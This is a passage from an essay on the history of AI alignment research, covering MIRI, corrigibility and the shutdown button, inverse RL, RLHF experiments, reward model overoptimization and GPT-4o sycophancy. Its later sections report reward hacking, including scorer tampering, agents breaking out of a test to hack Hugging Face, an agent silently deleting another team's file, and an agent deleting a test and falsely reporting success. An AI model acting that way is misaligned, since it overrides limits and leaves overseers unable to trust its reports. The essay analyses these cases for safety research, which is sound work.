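Soares also doubted that language models could reach fully automatic programming, and said he would be surprised if tools like Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter. In June 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models were so useful that the economy would keep growing for years even if all new training stopped, citing programming as his main example. This counts against Soares's view of how far the methods would go, though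 companies had also added a lot of RL. It is weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems are safe, and Christiano complained that MIRI's view on safety seemed compatible with almost anything happening until the very end.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI itself moved away from agent foundations before anyone had settled the argument. In 2017 it shifted its main focus to a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

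In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It was now trying to change how people behave. Christiano had told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that increasing the amount of technical research by 10% would be incredibly cheap, while an equally big change in people's behaviour would be "an epic project".

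In June 2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in the time available. A network meant as a new home for the researchers won only small grants, according to a comment on MIRI's newsletter (MIRI, 2024). In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member abramdemski (2024) said that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured funding.

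MIRI has never fully abandoned technical alignment research, but its recent output is mostly about governance. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) listed six new papers by its Technical Governance Team, all for a workshop on technical governance. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they thought time was too short. They did not conclude that the mathematics was wrong or unnecessary, or that prosaic alignment would work. Sabien still described the agent foundations team as a "slam dunk" for its time.

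### Writing the goal down

The most ambitious form of formal specification was a complete formula for human values. Some researchers instead tried to define a narrower property that would make an AI safe even if its goals were slightly wrong.

One candidate was corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects 10 points for carrying on with its task but only 3 for shutting down when someone presses the button, it has a reason to stop people from pressing it, while a reward of 15 for shutting down gives it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by frightening them. The designers could adjust the points so that the two totals are always equal, but then the agent has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any machine it creates. None of the proposals the researchers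 examined met all their requirements.

An agent might also leave the button alone and talk its operators out of using it. A rule against manipulating people would need a definition of manipulation, and writing one is nearly as hard as the original task of getting the machine to do what people want.

Another candidate was low impact. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and his co-authors, discussed it using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its way. Designers can't list every object the robot shouldn't break, so they might penalise it for any large change to its surroundings. But they then have to decide what counts as a change. If they compare the room with how it looked at the start, the robot may try to prevent changes that people make. If they compare it with what would have happened without the robot, the robot may undo what it was rewarded for doing.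 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without its help.

OpenAI's group set formal definitions aside because nobody had a satisfactory one, and because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. Even a perfect formula for human values, used as a reward, might produce a system that cares about something else. The researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward strengthens some of a trained system's ways of thinking, with results that designers may not predict, rather than becoming the system's goal. Christiano agreed that a policy can get a high reward without trying to get it.

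By 2026 AI companies were specifying their models' values in ordinary language. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic mostly explains good character to its models and adds a handful of hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Both companies could use ordinary language because language models can read it. This approach doesn't require a mathematical definition of "honest" before training begins, but nobody can prove that the finished model is honest.

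Some researchers want those proofs. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants designers to specify safety properties in advance and analyse a system's guarantees before using it. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, because cryptographers turned the vague word "secret" into a precise test. In one version, an attacker chooses two messages and receives one of them encrypted. The encryption passes if the attacker can't guess which message it is much better than by tossing a coin. No one knows whether "harmless" has a definition that works as well. RESI also counts impossibility results as progress, since they can show that a problem needs to be restated.

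### Working out values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes people's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary RL starts with a reward and finds behaviour that scores well. The inverse method needs no formula for human values, and it can learn from the enormous record of what people already do, so nobody has to label clips.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley proposed a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. A person and a robot play a game in which both are rewarded according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to watch and ask questions, and the person a reason to teach. The approach addressed a weakness of copying goals from observation, since a robot that watches someone drink coffee should learn to bring them coffee, not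 to seek coffee for itself.

The same researchers used this idea to explain why a robot might let people switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it explains the plan and lets the owner decide, and the owner always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Because the robot is unsure what its owner wants, it does best by leaving the switch alone and letting the owner decide.

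The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 10 × (0.6 − e), which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. The robot should therefore defer only if the owner is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should defer only to an owner who makes mistakes less than 1% of the time.

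Yudkowsky objected that once the robot had learned all it could from watching its owner, it would no longer be uncertain and so would have no reason to accept correction. If its designers had given it a faulty method for interpreting behaviour, it might be confident and wrong.

Christiano objected to the method itself. In 2015 he argued that even with a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation, it would still be hard to work out what the person wants, because people make mistakes. Someone who keeps smoking may value cigarettes more than their health, or may value their health and act against it. Telling which is true requires a theory of human error.

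A common model assumes that a person picks option a with probability proportional to

e^(βR(a)),

where R(a) is how much they value the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. Changing the sign of both β and R leaves every prediction the same. The data therefore can't distinguish someone who usually gets what they want from someone who wants the opposite and nearly always fails. Researchers have to assume that β is positive. This is a very safe assumption for most choices, but human error has much more structure than one number can describe. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved that a preference for simpler explanations is not enough to find the right one either.

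OpenAI's group kept part of this approach. The formula that trained its reward models is the same kind of model, with the reliability fixed in advance and an allowance for random mistakes. The group asked people to judge an AI's behaviour directly, because such judgments are easier to interpret than people's everyday behaviour. This reduced the problem of human error but did not solve it. When labellers chose copied summaries because copying was quick to check, the reward model learned to favour copying as though people preferred it.

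The cooperative version has developed slowly, partly because the robot has to consider many possible goals at once. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant that helped people build structures in a world based on Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant had to work out the goal as the person built, and it reduced the number of actions people needed. The researchers presented this as an alternative to RLHF, which can reward an assistant for deceiving the person who rates it. Whether it would work for a general-purpose language model is an open question. OpenAI's group had good arguments against relying on inverse RL alone, but those arguments apply less strongly to an assistant that can ask questions.

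### Practising in simulated worlds

Researchers who worked in small simulations wanted problems they could measure. In 2017 Jan Leike, who had also worked on learning from human comparisons, published eight "gridworlds" with colleagues at DeepMind. In each, an agent moves between squares on a small board and sees its reward but not a second, hidden score. In one of them, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly, while the hidden score also penalises pushing the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. The difference between the two scores measures the failure exactly, and nobody can measure the failures of a news article summary that way. Two leading RL agents of the time did not solve the set satisfactorily.

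OpenAI released its own version, Safety Gym, in November 2019, two months after the first results with GPT-2. Simulated robots had to reach places, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. Amodei was one of the three authors of the accompanying paper. The researchers proposed constrained RL, which finds the policy π that makes

J_reward(π) as large as possible, with J_cost(π) no greater than d.

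J_reward is the average total reward, J_cost is the average total harm, and d is a limit set by the designers. In ordinary RL, the designers of a self-driving car must choose a penalty for each collision before training. If the penalty is too low, the car crashes often and still earns a high reward, and if it is too high, the car may not drive at all. With constrained RL, they choose an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the penalty until the car meets that rate. In the Safety Gym tests, simple methods that adjusted the penalty kept to the limits better than a more sophisticated algorithm designed for the purpose.

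Irving and Askell complained that such environments left out values and the people who hold them. That is a convincing reason to study language too, but it doesn't make the simulated work useless, and OpenAI never treated it as useless. Many accidents involve no dispute over values, since everybody agrees that a robot shouldn't run into people.

The mathematics was also useful for language. In 2023 researchers at Peking University trained one model to predict how helpful people would find an answer and another to predict how harmful. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit, using an automatically adjusted penalty like those in Safety Gym. OpenAI's researchers had mostly lost interest in this route rather than shown that it didn't work. OpenAI stopped maintaining Safety Gym, and a group at Peking University built a successor.

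### Imitating people without reinforcement learning

Yudkowsky made the best argument for imitation while attacking Christiano's plan. If an AI system copies a trustworthy person exactly, its actions have only the properties that the person's actions would have. It has no reason to hide phone signals in a Rubik's Cube program unless the person would. An agent trained by RL to win someone's approval offers no such guarantee, because it may find ways to do so that no decent person would use. Yudkowsky thought this insight might one day prove vital.

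He didn't think anyone could make it work in time. Copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that plays Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar can't tell the difference needs more skill than one that beats him. Likewise, a person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A perfect imitation of a human would therefore need an AI that was already dangerously capable.

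An imperfect imitation might be safe or dangerous, depending on what it gets wrong. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent. He would have been less comfortable with a copy that people merely couldn't distinguish from Christiano, since it could do anything harmful that people fail to notice. Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation.

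Pretraining then made rough imitation easy, because a language model learns to continue text as its human authors would. Christiano later argued that Yudkowsky had overestimated how hard it would be to get useful and broadly decent behaviour this way. But liars and fanatics also write on the internet, and people who write that lying is wrong also lie. Choosing better examples for fine-tuning helps, but a model can copy the style of good work without the care behind it, as GPT-2 did when it learned from people's summaries.

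OpenAI's group wanted to go beyond imitation partly because imitation gives a model no credit for a good answer that differs from the human example. This flaw matters less when the examples are varied and plentiful. Imitation also makes it hard for a model to do better than the people it copies, which became more important as companies trained models to solve problems that few people can.

Christiano never claimed that RLHF was far more effective than imitation. In 2023 he wrote that imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that the difference between a version of GPT-3.5 trained on good examples and one trained with RLHF was modest. Some safety researchers considered imitation safer. He thought this was probably false for equally useful models, but he was uncertain, suspected that the difference was small, and said that experiments were needed to find out. Pure imitation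 is therefore the alternative for which the group had the least evidence either way. Developers have mostly combined it with RL, so they have had little commercial reason to find out how far it could go alone.

### Waiting for the shape of powerful AI

Many AI researchers in the 2010s thought alignment could wait. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought researchers had no productive way to start, because nobody knew what such a machine would look like. Work on the wrong design would be wasted, and later researchers would have better tools.

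Christiano's answer relied on his forecast, under which existing methods already provided a rough design. He argued that people should be worried if nobody could do useful work with that design, and that if alignment turned out to be easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on.

Christiano nevertheless agreed with part of the case for waiting. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, because they could then observe interesting forms of reward hacking and deception. Early work would provide methods and experienced people for that period. It was valuable partly because the period might be too short to build a field from nothing. In a discussion from December 2022 published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano guessed that the period would be short. He expected concern about the risks to delay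 AI by three to six months if they looked significant but subtle, and by one or two years in a typical scenario that was heading for disaster.

Gabriel Alfour, speaking for Conjecture, doubted that the early work would carry over. He expected AI systems to change in kind once they could use the internet and other outside tools. For example, they might keep notes outside the model, where methods for reading its internal workings would miss them. Christiano replied that researchers could look for methods with no particular reason to fail just when failure became catastrophic, and could test most of these methods on weaker systems. Both were addressing the question Ng had raised, and by 2022 they could discuss it in terms of real models.

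MIRI now wants AI developers to wait for safety research, the opposite of Ng's advice that safety researchers should wait for AI. Irving agrees with MIRI on that point. When 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably pick a date in the past. Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI would wait much longer. They think people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to those smarter humans.

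### The partial return of theory

At OpenAI, Irving had moved from mathematical models to experiments with language. By June 2026 he had moved part of the way back, as chief scientist of a new nonprofit, Resolution. Reed (2026), who interviewed him that month, described its plan as a portfolio of neglected research bets. Resolution began with six areas:

- learning theory, which studies what training teaches a system and why;
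- scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they couldn't judge alone;
- complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs;
- personas, the human-like characters that models pick up from text;
- agent foundations;
- philosophy.

It planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Several founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured academic job to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment.

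Irving returned to theory because nobody has data from superintelligent systems. Companies can experiment on their strongest models, and researchers can sometimes design a small experiment that reproduces a future difficulty. Another option is to write a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask whether a method of supervising it would work. Irving said nobody can currently prove that any method in use would succeed even in such a model. He thinks AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of machine learning have taught them that experiments work. He allows that they might be right, so he wants people to pursue both experiments and theory.

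He also thinks AI could help with the shortage of time that made MIRI's leaders give up. A program can check a mathematical proof, so AI systems can train on proofs with a verifiable reward and may automate theory sooner than experimental work. Resolution is spending heavily on this. Someone commenting on the departure of MIRI's team in 2024 had similarly wanted agent foundations to be ready in case AI could soon help with the research.

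MIRI pursued agent foundations to understand intelligence before anyone built it, whereas Resolution starts from the companies' training methods and hopes to tell the companies which algorithms will fail and which might work. Christiano's objection that agent foundations put off the main difficulties has less force against Resolution's work, because its theorists are working on those difficulties directly.

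Irving has become interested in theory but does not share Yudkowsky's conclusions. When they debated before an audience in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving used an agreed hand signal to show strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

Automated proof may not help with the hardest part of Irving's plan, which is choosing realistic assumptions. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but no program can yet check that the assumptions describe a real AI system. For example, a theorem about supervision might assume that a model can always find the flaw in a false argument. If a real model can't, the supervision can fail even though the proof is correct.

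## Whether human feedback makes language models do what people want

A language model trained only on text continues whatever it receives. If someone types a request, the model may answer it or add three more requests of the same kind, because either could follow the request on a web page. Supporters of RLHF think it fixes common failures like this one and makes models invent fewer facts. Critics think it teaches models to give answers that look good to the people who rate them, which may not be good answers when the raters can't tell the difference.

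OpenAI's own experiments give some support to both views. The experiments measure behaviour, but Christiano defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, so no behavioural result could completely answer his question.

### The second attempt at summaries

The 2019 summaries had turned out to be mostly copies, so the Reflection team tried again, now led by Christiano. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) changed the labelling more than the algorithm. According to OpenAI, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying. The researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with them. When a labeller and a researcher compared the same two summaries, they agreed 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and guessing would have given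 50%.

The team also trained on Reddit posts instead of news articles, because copying an article's opening works too well as a summary. Labellers still preferred an article's first three sentences to a summary written by a person. This time the researchers checked those judgements and mostly agreed with them, so the labellers of 2019 may have been less careless than they seemed.

The researchers first fine-tuned models in the style of GPT-3 on summaries that the Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons and used RL to train the policy against it with a KL penalty, much as before. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the users' summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users, the figure was 43%.

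Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 6.7 billion parameters to Reddit users' own 70% of the time. Part of this came from length, because labellers tended to like longer summaries and the policy learned to write as much as the limit allowed. After a correction for length, the figure was 65%. Labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of this policy's summaries and 23% of the users'. OpenAI acknowledged that summaries written quickly by Reddit users are not a high standard.

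The same policy also summarised news articles without further training. It did almost as well as a model of equal size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. So it had learned something about summarising in general, although the same team of labellers judged the summaries.

All this took thousands of hours of labellers' time, whereas the comparisons for an Atari game had cost about $36. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend as much again on excellent human summaries for a model to imitate. Their experiment so far shows that training on comparisons worked better than imitating ordinary summaries, but not whether comparisons were the best use of the money.

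### From one task to any instruction

Two years later OpenAI applied the method to whatever its customers typed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and the training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate answers like these.
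2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking is efficient, because putting nine answers in order settles 36 comparisons.
3. RL trained the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts from customers.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which helps explain the result. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers put examples of good answers before each request to GPT-3.

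InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could follow some instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But both groups came from the same suppliers, so this is only a modest check on whether the preferences were specific to one team.

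Training the largest model with RL took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. At first, RL made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the RL stage removed most of this loss. A method that made models safer but noticeably less capable might have had few users.

InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as many without that request. When the researchers asked for the most biased answer possible, its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's because it followed instructions better. The smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on one test.

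The largest model also hedged too much, giving several possible answers to a simple question with one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knew, and the reward model had probably learned to treat hedging as a sign of quality.

The models in both papers were far weaker than those of 2026, and labellers could check many of the answers by reading a few paragraphs. On such tasks, supporters were right that human feedback fixed common failures cheaply. But "what people want" meant what a few dozen contractors chose under OpenAI's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that these contractors did not represent everyone the models would affect.

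### How quality falls when training goes too far

A policy that writes summaries can exploit its reward model's mistakes, as the Pong agent did. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge the results. A little training improved the summaries, but after a lot of training, people preferred those with lower predicted scores.

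In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The overtrained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later became abusive.

Using people to measure this effect in detail would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

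They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. With RL, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The starting score is 0 by definition. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1).

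Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The true score is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 at d = 2.7, then drops to 0.98 at d = 5. By d = 7.4 it is back to 0, and all the benefit of training is gone. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues attributed the shortfall to two main causes. The first is noise in the reward model's scores. If the model's errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. Noise alone would slow the improvement but not reverse it. They attributed the decline mostly to the second cause, answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would give higher scores to longer answers even when they had become absurdly long.

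The researchers also found a similar curve, d(α − βd), for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the results were regular enough that they could use it to predict what would happen up to 60,000.

They also compared possible remedies. Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The KL penalty, the main safeguard in the 2019 experiments, had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

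Fresh labels look more promising. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal stages and build a new reward model for each. If every new model is as good as the first and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the example above, reaching d = 7.4 in four stages would raise the final score from 0 to about 5.1. A gain that large is unlikely in practice, because the formula must stop holding when the stages become very short.

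Supporters can treat these curves as an engineering guide to when to stop optimizing and what to buy. The experiment could not test the critics' main worry, that a policy might fool its evaluator, because the gold model was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this, citing the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold for stronger ones.

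### When people approve of the wrong thing

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the method's problems into fundamental ones and tractable ones, which better practice could address. For instance, companies often pay evaluators per example, which encourages evaluators to cut corners. Companies could instead pay by the hour, as OpenAI had already tried. They could also recruit more representative groups. About half of OpenAI's evaluators were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34.

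A problem counted as fundamental if solving it would require a method other than RLHF. Two examples were that people cannot judge difficult work well and that a model can mislead them. Training rewards answers that people approve of, so when a confident wrong answer gets more approval than a hesitant right one, RL makes the confident answer more likely.

Whether a problem with RLHF is "fundamental" depends partly on what counts as RLHF. OpenAI's group had always planned to give human judges help from AI, and someone could call the result either an improved form of RLHF or a replacement for it. But the survey's point about misleading answers doesn't depend on the label. If labellers prefer flattering answers, collecting more of their comparisons will only reinforce the flattery, as with the simulated hand.

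Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. Casper and colleagues noted that models trained only on text were sycophantic too. Human feedback had not eliminated the problem and sometimes made it worse, but nobody knew how much of it the feedback had caused.

OpenAI provided a much clearer case in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

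OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

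OpenAI failed to catch the problem before release for a related reason. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism critics described, because a company rewarded what users approved of in the moment and got a model that told them what they wanted to hear. It is weaker evidence against carefully supervised labelling, because users clicking a button mid-conversation have no instructions and are judging answers about themselves. OpenAI did not say what made up its main reward signal, so the episode can't show whether trained labellers would have prevented the flattery or only made it more subtle.

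Sycophancy may also be getting worse while other faults disappear. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, described a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half of the weaknesses vanished, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses grew, including agreeing with the user. Critics would expect this pattern, since a reader can look up a false reference but may never notice undeserved agreement. The pattern doesn't prove that human feedback was the cause, because the companies changed much else about training in the same years.

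### What companies train on now

By 2026, human comparisons were one of several training signals. In its earlier account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it first fine-tuned a model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then used RL with many rewards at once, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

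AI feedback replaces some of the labellers with a language model. Anthropic published an influential version in December 2022. A language model compared two answers according to a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons. People still compared answers for helpfulness. AI feedback is much cheaper than human labelling, and a company can change the standard by editing a principle. People still decide what counts as good when they write the principles, but they don't look at most of the judgements.

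Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, keeps the comparisons and drops the separate reward model. It turns round the 2019 formula for a perfectly trained policy, so that the policy itself implies a reward for every answer. With π as the policy, ρ as the original model and β once again as the strength of the KL penalty, this reward is

s(y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

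plus a quantity that is the same for all answers to one prompt. That quantity cancels when someone compares two answers, so the formula from the games becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Training can adjust the policy directly until this formula fits the labellers' choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy is twice as likely as the original model to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B. Then s(A) − s(B) is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 53%. If labellers nearly always choose A, training will push the two probabilities much further apart.

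The problem that Gao and colleagues measured persists in methods that drop the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods follow the same curve as RL, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for length did not stop the fall in quality and may have made it worse.

Verifiable rewards need neither labellers nor a reward model, and their growth is the largest departure from the original plan.

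Written specifications and character training deal with behaviour that no program can check. In a form of character training that Anthropic described in 2024, its model Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, answered each in several ways, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the trait. A reward model then learned from the rankings. People chose the traits and examined the results but did not label the answers.

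Much of the 2019 method survives. Developers still start from a pretrained model and use RL, and where they learn from preferences, they still ask which of two answers is better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits its reward models to pairs of answers with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, and cites their paper for it. But a smaller share of the judgements now comes directly from people. Companies don't publish how much weight each reward gets, so outsiders can't say how small that share has become.

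This only partly matches what OpenAI's researchers had planned. They wanted AI to help people judge, but now an AI system often judges instead. Verifiable rewards weren't part of their case for human feedback.

### Cheating when a program does the marking

A model can't earn a verifiable reward through flattery, but it can still cheat. If the reward depends on passing software tests, a model can write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers instead of one that works, or it might change the tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told AI agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before any of them could see a teammate's work, 33% cheated.

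InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test in July 2026. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Their success on the evaluation did not depend on impressing a human rater.

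In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from the cheating test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which allow a comparison between developers. Gray Swan ran agents from 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which they cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

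| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means very little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models that cheated least. Both companies rely heavily on RL, so heavy RL training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The developer doesn't explain all the variation, though, because Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

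The tracker measures what models do, but it can't show which part of their training is responsible. A low score might come from better automatic tests, penalties for cheating, character training, or human judgements of the agents' work, so the table doesn't rank how well companies use human feedback. Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that test.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A programmer who finds that an agent has edited the tests can lock the test files, which closes the loophole for every later run. There is no such fix when raters like flattery, so the company has to find better raters, ask them better questions, or aim for something other than what people approve of in the moment.

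Some misbehaviour is hard to assign to either kind. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. One agent failed to convert a software test, deleted it, and told the user it had finished converting the tests. Deleting the test looks like a habit learned from automatic marking, and reporting success looks like one learned from human approval, but the transcript doesn't show where either came from.

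Complaints from users suggest that sycophancy and reward hacking are both common outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A classifier labelled 328 of them as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from places such as GitHub, where programmers discuss their work. People who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to complain about it, so the counts probably understate sycophancy more than reward hacking.

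Counts of cheating have a similar weakness, because a model that became better at hiding its cheating would look like one that had stopped. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search the records of its own tests for cheating. It treats the results as a lower limit because the search may miss some cases.

### What would settle the question

Supporters and critics would expect different results if someone repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with people instead of a gold model. Researchers could train one pretrained model against human comparisons, saving a copy at regular intervals. Ordinary raters would spend a few minutes comparing each copy's answers with those of the original model. Specialists would then spend a day checking the same answers without knowing the raters' choices.

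If both verdicts improved throughout training, the critics' fear would be exaggerated, at least for work that specialists can check. If the raters' approval kept rising while the specialists' verdict fell, the critics would be right, and the point where the two diverged would show developers how much training was safe. The same test on a model trained with AI feedback would show whether the same tricks work on an AI judge as on a hurried person.

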